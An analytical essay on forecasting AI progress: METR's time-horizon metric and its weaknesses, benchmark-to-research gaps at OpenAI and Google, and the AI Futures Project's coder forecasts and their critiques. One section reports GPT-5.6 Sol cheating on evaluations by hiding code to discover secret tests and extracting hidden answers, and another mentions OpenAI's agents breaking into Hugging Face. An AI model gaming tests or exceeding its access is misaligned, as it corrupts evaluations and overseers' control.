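Some of the changes in the table don't reflect any change in the AI. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55% between the two sets of tasks and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, although neither model had changed. The trend became steeper because the estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark. They depend on which humans set the times and which tasks are included, and the logistic curve is used for convenience rather than derived from a theory of how an AI's reasoning breaks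 down.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and Barry recalculated models' 50% horizons without them. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the excluded tasks included a few machine-learning research problems on which it had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at problems of this type in general, which makes it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. Barry attributed the drop to noise from the small number of tasks.

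For a model near the top of the benchmark, a better score can shorten the 50% horizon. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them make a shallower curve fit better. The shallower curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. Failures on very long tasks would lower the 50% horizon, but the benchmark has no such tasks. Barry's change made the curve steeper, which reversed both effects.

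The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though Barry was very unsure how large the effect is.

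Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons instead. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so it ignores people who worked on a task for hours and gave up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) put the increase at 28 to 47%. Kwa had defended leaving failed attempts out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

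The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If METR overestimates the length of every task by 50%, every model's horizon is 50% too long, but the ratio between last year's model and this year's stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. This could happen, for example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check. Similarly, if METR's estimates for the long tasks without human timings are too high or too low, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

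Cheating has caused the largest disagreement over a single model. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting such attempts as successes would have raised the 50% horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, with little effect on METR's conclusions. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to discover the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

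| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leaves them out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| As successes | more than 270 h | – |

None of the three ways to score an attempt in which a model cheats is satisfactory. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval around the resulting estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

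METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a measurement interpreted using the trend is not independent evidence that the trend has continued. The cheating is also informative, because getting around the limits of a test is closer to what the takeover argument is about than most of the tasks are.

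### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 does not represent the same amount of progress as the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though the two take up equal space on METR's chart because both are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian used a method from the theory of exams, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated the AIs as students and the tasks as questions. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, but Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship take any shape as long as longer tasks were never easier on average. The resulting curve was close to a straight line over most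 of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that took people half an hour were therefore not much harder for AI than tasks that took them a few minutes. An AI could go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a fairly small improvement, but needed a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they fitted the curves to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their predictions beat those of the best version of METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

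So the finding is more useful for interpreting progress in 2023 and 2024 than for judging whether Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that their estimates of the AIs' abilities, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore rank AIs well by ability even where its hours and minutes are somewhat wrong.

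The same problem matters more for tasks longer than a day, where version 1.1 had almost no data. There might be another flat stretch there, or a steep one. At a doubling every 3.6 months, going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working month would take a little over seven months. It could take less if month-long tasks are not much harder for AI than week-long ones, but the trend could stall if they require something that week-long tasks do not, such as learning a new field.

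Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Unlike an extra degree Celsius, an extra point on a benchmark or an extra doubling of the horizon does not always represent the same increase. On this view, "AI is improving exponentially" is a claim about hours of human time, not about intelligence.

This problem affects forecasts of milestones less than forecasts of trends. A forecast that AI will reach a 50% horizon of one month on a named set of tasks can be right even if some doublings are harder than others. But the forecaster still needs a reason to expect the doublings to continue at a predictable rate, and equal difficulty would have been a good one.

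### Whether the growth will level off

Exponential growth eventually stops, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025. The paper presents this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and does not claim to have refuted METR.

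Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential did, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They minimised the error in the horizon itself, while METR minimises the error in its logarithm. Measured in minutes, the horizons of early models are so short that almost any curve fits them, so the result depends mainly on the last few models. Ge and colleagues also tested their curve only on the data they had used to fit it.

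New data soon contradicted this version of the hypothesis, which puts the inflection point in June 2025. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR had estimated 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before June 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released shortly after, so the curve should have levelled off at roughly four hours. Eleven days after the paper's date of 9 February 2026, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, and even the bottom of that model's very wide interval was above five hours.

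Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. In it, an AI's horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training the AI to reason step by step before it answers. Each ability follows its own S-curve. As one levels off the other takes over, so the product can look exponential for years and then flatten when no new source of improvement arrives. They estimated that the reasoning ability would reach its inflection point in June 2026, and that their forecast would fall below METR's from about July. METR's November update found no slowdown, but it used a partly new set of tasks, so it isn't a clean test of the forecast. Either way, a trend that depends on a series of breakthroughs will end if the breakthroughs stop.

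METR rejects the sigmoid because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because a sigmoid fitted only to the early part of the curve can have almost any ceiling, depending on small details of the data. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust a particular date for a plateau, but it also means that the data can't rule out a plateau.

Growth could also become faster than exponential. An AI that could do everything humans can would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, but steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon. Kwa considers this a good argument but notes there is little data on when the curve would bend upwards. In one well-known forecasting model, different assumptions about the bend can move the date at which AI replaces a company's programmers from 2028 to 2050.

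### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

METR has published corrections of the most common misreadings, both on its results page and in Kwa's note of January 2026. If an AI has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it does not follow that:

- The AI can work on its own for two hours. The two hours are human time, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.
- It can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
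- It can do two hours of an experienced employee's work. The people METR timed had not seen the project before, so they were more like new hires or freelancers. Someone who knew the code would often finish sooner.
- A company can hand over every task shorter than two hours. Some tasks need near-perfect reliability, and someone may have to check the results.
- It is clearly better than an AI with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. When METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
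- An AI with a four-hour horizon would automate twice as much work. It might need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

An AI cannot reach a longer time horizon by doing more short tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

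Kwa worried that the measure might stop having a clear meaning at horizons of months or years. Most projects of that length involve other people, and none of METR's tasks at the time included any exchange with a human. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular advice from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without advice. Kwa wrote that there was no right answer, because METR had no tasks that would distinguish the two.

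## Whether benchmark task length carries over to real research

Forecasts of automated AI research often extend the trend in time horizons, assuming that an AI that can complete week-long benchmark tasks can also do week-long pieces of research. By late 2026 the best models had reportedly reached time horizons of about a working week. If the assumption holds, AI companies should be able to give their agents week-long research projects and have them finish roughly half. Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that the agents are far from this, though people disagree about how far and whether the gap is shrinking.

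The newsletter Understanding AI describes benchmark tasks as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". Much research has none of these properties. Suppose a researcher spends a week finding out why a new training method works on small models but fails on large ones. Nobody can write a program in advance to mark the work, because nobody knows the answer. The researcher has to know what colleagues have already tried and which odd results are worth pursuing, and may decide partway through that the original question was the wrong one. METR's tasks leave out most of this so that a program can mark them. METR acknowledges the problem. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's original paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring.

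Automatic scoring also affects what AI learns. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying things and finding out whether they worked, which is easiest when a program can check the result. Newsroom America reports that this training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. AI may therefore improve fastest at the work benchmarks measure best.

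Benchmarks made of AI research problems have some of the same weaknesses. In July, METR (2026) wrote that these problems often don't reflect research at the frontier. An agent might do well on textbook problems and still be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimised heavily. Most of these benchmarks also have no human score for comparison, or only a score for 8 or 40 hours of work, so it is hard to tell how much human research a score represents.

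If agents can handle research tasks only a tenth as long as the benchmark tasks they can handle, and that ratio stays fixed, forecasters can still use the benchmark trend to predict automated research by adding a fixed delay. If the task length agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, that delay is about a year. But if agents improve more slowly at research than on benchmarks, the delay keeps growing, and forecasters can't get a date from the benchmark trend alone.

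### Tasks that need judgement

One way to investigate this is to make the benchmark more like research, as Kinniment and colleagues did with the judgement tasks in METR's November update. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

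Designing evaluations is a good test because it is part of METR's own research. A useful evaluation must measure something that matters, be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and resist cheating. Experts have to judge whether a design does all this, so the task can't have the instant, automatic marking that makes coding easy to train on. Scoring philosophical arguments tests the related skill of telling good reasoning from bad without an answer key.

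The failure on evaluation design doesn't show how far the models fell short, because a model whose designs are nearly good enough would get the same score as one whose designs are hopeless. Many ideas from human researchers are useless too, and METR's staff presumably set a high bar for adding something to their own work. The comparison with humans on philosophical arguments is easier to interpret, though it is further from the daily work of an AI company. Together, the two results are evidence that long horizons on coding tasks do not guarantee good research judgement. They don't show how quickly judgement is improving. Measuring that would require testing several models on the same tasks over time.

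### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

Another way is to look at what happens when researchers give agents real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how coding agents performed inside the company. OpenAI grouped the tasks that its researchers gave to agents by how long each would take a person, and estimated how often the agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

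| Estimated human time | Finished without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, but in October the agents still failed to finish most half-day tasks on their own. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true because the intern works under human direction, while the table includes only work that agents finished alone.

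An agent that needs an intervention can still be useful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier data for January to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. Counting the tasks where they had occasional help, the agents completed more than twice as many in this group as they did alone. A researcher might step in because the agent is stuck, or because the researcher has thought of a better experiment after seeing the first results.

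EconoTimes reports that, in a hypothetical trade, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. An AI can evidently be very useful to a research team long before it can do the team's work unsupervised.

Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running finished models for users. Some of this difference may come from task length, if serving code tends to involve longer tasks. Even so, the low figure is surprising because it is for programming, the skill that benchmarks test most. Serving code has to run extremely efficiently on expensive hardware, so it may be the kind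 of heavily optimised work for which METR expected benchmark success to be a poor guide.

A single time horizon for "AI research" hides the variation between tasks. A company could automate the monitoring of its training runs and still need engineers to write its serving code. The tasks that agents do worst may matter more to the intelligence explosion argument than their average performance, because people would still have to do those tasks.

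### How delegation changes the trend

The rise from 23% to 46% does not necessarily mean that the agents became twice as good, because OpenAI did not give them the same tasks in March and October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents can finish 60% of tidy tasks and 10% of messy ones, and that neither rate changes. In March, 26% of the tasks researchers hand over are tidy, so the overall success rate is 23%. By October, the researchers have learned what the agents are good at, and 72% of the tasks they hand over are tidy. The overall success rate doubles to 46%, even though the agents have not improved.

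The success rate can also understate progress. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder work they would once have kept for themselves, so the rate could stay flat while the agents improved a great deal. Sorting the tasks by length doesn't solve either problem, because two four-hour tasks can require very different amounts of judgement.

At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September, although the rise may partly reflect a switch to more expensive models. OpenAI's tally of contributions to safety and alignment also rose 77% between January and September, as the company hired new people and moved staff into safety work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these changes in agent use and research subject raised or lowered the success rates.

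OpenAI could fairly easily check how much of the improvement is real by giving a sample of its October tasks to the model its researchers were using in March. If that model finished about 23% of them, most of the improvement would be real, but if it finished 40%, most of the change would come from the choice of tasks.

Researchers presumably avoid delegating some of the work they expect agents to do badly, so the 46% success rate is probably higher than the agents would achieve on a random sample of the company's research.

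### Why a randomised trial no longer works

Randomly choosing the tasks on which programmers can use AI would remove the bias. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* presents this result alongside METR's exponential trend.

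The best model of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about an hour, yet in the trial, AI that could often complete hour-long benchmark tasks made experts slower at their own work. This can happen because an expert who knows the code may write a change faster than they can explain it to an AI and check the result. The trial is still a reason not to infer productivity from benchmark scores, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026.

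METR tried to repeat the measurement, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. The remaining tasks were therefore those AI was likely to help with least, so the study would underestimate the benefit.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. A developer working alone might need an hour for each of three tasks. With three agents running at the same time, each task might take 90 minutes from start to finish. Each task then looks 50% slower, even though the developer finishes all three in 90 minutes instead of three hours.

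METR decided to change the design and look into alternatives, including automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts. Transcripts are plentiful and come from real work, but they have the same delegation problem because they record only the tasks that people chose to give to an agent. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so it becomes harder to find out what they would have done on their own.

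### Factors of 33 and 41

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' own data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam compared OpenAI's figures, and similar ones in the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with three estimates based on benchmarks or forecasts. Each number in this table is the estimated 80% horizon divided by the company's internal 80% horizon:

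| Estimate | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the benchmark scores of matching models | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the benchmark scores of the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest test of whether benchmark results carry over, because it compares models of the same ability. The second tests a particular scenario, and the third compares the best model anywhere with the agents at one company.

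Naam put the best model's benchmark horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These are 80% horizons, which are always much shorter than 50% horizons, so they can be consistent with the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. As a check, I fitted METR's logistic curve to the two success rates that EconoTimes reports for October, using the geometric midpoint of each time range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). This gives a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close enough to Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI to make that figure believable.

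The 16-minute estimate is also imprecise. It lies well outside the range of the two data points, and if the success rate on the longer tasks were 34% or 36% instead of 35%, it would be 20 or 13 minutes.

The figure of 26.7 hours is more doubtful. It is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, into a METR horizon. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by 1 September, the 80% horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks. Transformer notes that 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to 50% horizons, which reportedly double about every 3.6 months. The best models may have jumped ahead of the trend over the summer, but the conversion may also exaggerate their horizons. The factors of 133 and 177 therefore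 deserve much less weight than 33 and 41.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is consistent with a low internal horizon. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. If agents could reliably do day-long pieces of research, the lack of significant acceleration would be hard to explain.

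### Three objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the ECI might not be the right measure. A model can do well on an average of many benchmarks without being unusually good at long tasks. And because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in the index can become a large error in hours.

This is a reason to distrust the exact factors, but part of the gap remains when the index is left out. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon on METR's own tasks is about 70 minutes, roughly six times the internal horizon that Naam's figures imply for OpenAI, even though OpenAI's researchers had newer models by then. The 50% comparison doesn't need the index either. Reports about GPT-6 Astra suggest that the agents at OpenAI could complete benchmark tasks of about 40 hours. If so, their benchmark horizon was about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from the company's own tasks.

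Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so data from those two would understate what the best AI can do. That could explain some of the gap in the bottom row of the table, which uses the best model anywhere. It can't explain the 33 and the 41, since a better model at Anthropic should also score higher on the benchmark. To close that gap, Anthropic would need to get more real research out of a model with the same score, perhaps by using better tools or dividing work better between people and agents.

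Outsiders can't check whether benchmark task length carries over to real research. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on privileged access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

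The third objection is that real research can include impossible tasks. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to fix a bug in the wrong file or make an unworkable idea work. The resulting failures are weak evidence of the agent's ability, but like faulty tasks in a benchmark, they shorten its horizon most when the required reliability is high.

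If 20% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's time ranges were impossible, the October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 57.5% and about 44%, and the same curve would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. That would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could explain the whole gap only if they were much more common, and it seems unlikely that even a third of a company's assignments are impossible.

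The two sides also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task it counts as three hours might take METR's newcomers ten. Some of Naam's factor of 33 would then come from the difference in whose time is measured. If newcomers took three times as long, for example, the factor would fall to 11, or to about 4 with the correction for impossible tasks.

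### Whether the gap is growing

These objections don't refute the claim that real research lags well behind benchmarks, but they do make the size of the lag uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from a few-fold to more than thirtyfold. This uncertainty matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, as long as the ratio is stable. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 4 means a delay of about seven months, and a factor of 33 means a delay of about eighteen.

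Naam argues that the ratio is not stable. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than in either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart. If Naam is right, adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend would still give dates that are too early.

The figures for March and October are less clear. Fitting the same curve to the March success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. But the 80% figures are too sensitive to rounding to be a good measure of growth. A change of one percentage point in the success rate on the longer tasks would put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes, a range that overlaps with October's. The 50% figures are more reliable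 but still rough, and changes in delegation could have raised or lowered them.

If the internal 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, then by about mid-2028 OpenAI's agents would have even odds of finishing a 40-hour research task alone, roughly two years after models reached that length on benchmarks. The 80% horizon would take longer to reach 40 hours. A forecaster who accepts Naam's argument for slower growth should expect later dates, while one who thinks OpenAI's researchers have been giving the agents increasingly hard work should expect earlier ones.

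## AI that replaces a company's programmers

Forecasters who extend the trend in task length have to choose an endpoint. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, chose the point at which AI could do all of an AI company's programming, because it thought very fast AI progress might follow within months. The group has defined that point in two ways.

### Superhuman Coder and Automated Coder

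Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder" (SC). An AI system is an SC if it meets these conditions:

- With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each copy finishes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
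- The copies can do coding tasks in any of the company's research specialities. Writing the code for an experiment counts as coding, but thinking of the experiment or deciding whether it deserves priority does not.

A company with 500 research engineers would therefore have 15,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Together they could do as much coding as 450,000 engineers as good as its best.

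In December 2025 the group switched to a weaker milestone, the "automated coder" (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI has to replace the existing engineers, but it no longer has to match 30 sped-up copies of each one, and the definition doesn't limit its share of the computing budget.

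In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland added that the comparison leaves out the disruption of removing AI from everyone's work. He also pointed out that human engineers might still be useful after AC arrives, even though the company could do without them.

Even definitions this careful are easy to misread. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, first took the SC definition to mean that all the extra, faster agents would together do only as much work as the existing staff. On that reading, the 15,000 agents do the work of 500 engineers instead of 450,000, and SC becomes an easier milestone than AC.

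The best-known critique of the forecast, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, appears to change the meaning in a different way. It describes an SC as an AI that can do "the job of an AI researcher" 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. Taken literally, that job includes choosing experiments as well as coding them. The mistake is easy to make, because Lifland and Jurkovic's own notes on speed and cost compare the SC with "the best human researchers". They also expected the first SC to be at least as good at choosing experiments as the median researcher at a leading company, although the definition did not require it. Little in titotal's critique depends on the paraphrase, but a reader who learned the term there might conclude that an SC could start an intelligence explosion by itself.

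### Extending the trend to full automation

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one extends METR's trend:

1. Start with the 80% time horizon of the best public model. In March 2025 this was 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Estimate how long the horizon takes to double. Their median was 4.5 months.
3. Decide whether the doublings will speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would keep taking the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.
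4. Choose the horizon that counts as full automation of coding. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
5. Add about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than they have released.
6. Shorten the result, because better AI will speed up AI research along the way.

Most of these quantities are ranges. A program draws a value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates.

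Step 4 adjusts for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland thought that an SC would need a horizon of about six months on the work engineers actually do, measured by how long the best humans take. He raised this to 10 years to account for METR's tasks and its way of timing people. That twentyfold adjustment falls within the range that later data from AI companies support, though those data aren't enough to determine whether a factor of 5 or 30 would have been better.

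The table shows how long steps 1 to 4 take with the median values, counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

| | Required horizon of 10 years | Required horizon of 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10 |
| Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 45 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last | 37 months | 29 months |

The two forecasters' requirements produce dates more than two years apart if the doublings don't speed up, but eight months apart if they do, because the later doublings then take so little time. The choice of curve therefore also determines how much the choice of requirement matters.

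When doublings take a constant time, changing the requirement shifts the date by the number of doublings between the old requirement and the new one, multiplied by the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about six months. Raising it from one month to ten years adds about 6.9 doublings and delays the date by about 28 months. Lifland's 80% interval for the requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years, which at the same rate corresponds to about four and a half years of progress.

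Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thinks full automation requires from three years to one in the spring 2026 update, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was reasonable, since a model that is more useful than its measured horizon implies is evidence that full automation needs a shorter horizon. But the same model's long measured horizon had also helped persuade him that the trend was faster. One model therefore changed the forecast in two ways, and only the change to the trend came from a measurement. Nobody has a test that could show whether one year is a better requirement than three.

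### Adding up the gaps

The second method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, estimates the differences between benchmark and job one at a time. It starts when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems from METR. They estimated that the best human would average about this score given eight hours per problem. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates:

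| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines instead of 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
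| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The median of the total would be higher, because a gap can exceed its median by much more than it can fall below it. Of the three forecasters, FutureSearch expected extending task length to take the least time, so its later date comes entirely from the other gaps.

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the disagreements, the largest of which was about feedback. Developers train AI with tests and human ratings, but a six-month project with a vague goal has no quick test. Schwarz argued that if people need six months to produce an example of good work or to check a result, training an AI to do such projects would be unlikely to take much less. This is a good argument for a delay of at least six months, but not for six months per task, because many people could prepare examples at the same time. Schwarz also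 thought that a 20,000-line change to a huge codebase is a different kind of task from a small change, and so might need new training methods. Another worry was that even when humans have chosen the project, a team of agents has to divide the work and combine the results.

The two sides also disagreed about how fast the price of a given amount of AI output was falling. Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. This disagreement matters much less for AC than for SC, because AC does not require 30 times the speed or number.

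Lifland reviewed Schwarz's post, and the AI Futures team had already conceded part of the argument about feedback. Progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised them, but it had affected real work less than they expected. Lifland's overall forecast was also later than his model's, to allow for problems that might have been left out of the model, and in August 2026 he wrote that the later date now looked more accurate.

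Titotal had a different complaint about this method. The write-up fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicts that AI will reach 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation instead uses dates that the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland, whose range extended to 2031, said that the curve had informed the choice. The forecasters published their ranges, but a reader could easily think that the data had produced them.

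### A curve that reaches infinity

Titotal mainly criticized the accelerating curve in the simpler method. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. One reader tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for an SC.

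Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that if the experiment gives the AI a horizon of nanoseconds, it should also give it a much longer doubling time, because they think doublings get easier as AI gets more capable. This answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The original simulation also included no range of uncertainty for that 10% figure.

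Past data can't settle the matter. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other only a few months. The AI Futures team agreed that many curves fit, and said that they rely more on two conceptual arguments. One is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The other is that long projects draw on the same few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 100-year project probably has most of the skills for a 500-year one. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, by contrast, means learning many unrelated things.

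Titotal doubted that this applies to current AI, which learns from examples, because examples of year-long projects are much rarer than tutorials for short ones. This doubt is serious because the conceptual arguments make it plausible that growth speeds up eventually, but a forecast for the next few years depends on when.

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research down in 2022. The team traced this to a bug in step 6. They had estimated that AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that an SC would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway to an SC, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. According to a note now on Lifland and Jurkovic's page, the error made the median about nine months too early. After corrections prompted by titotal and another reader, and a few the team found itself, Lifland's median in the simpler model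 moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

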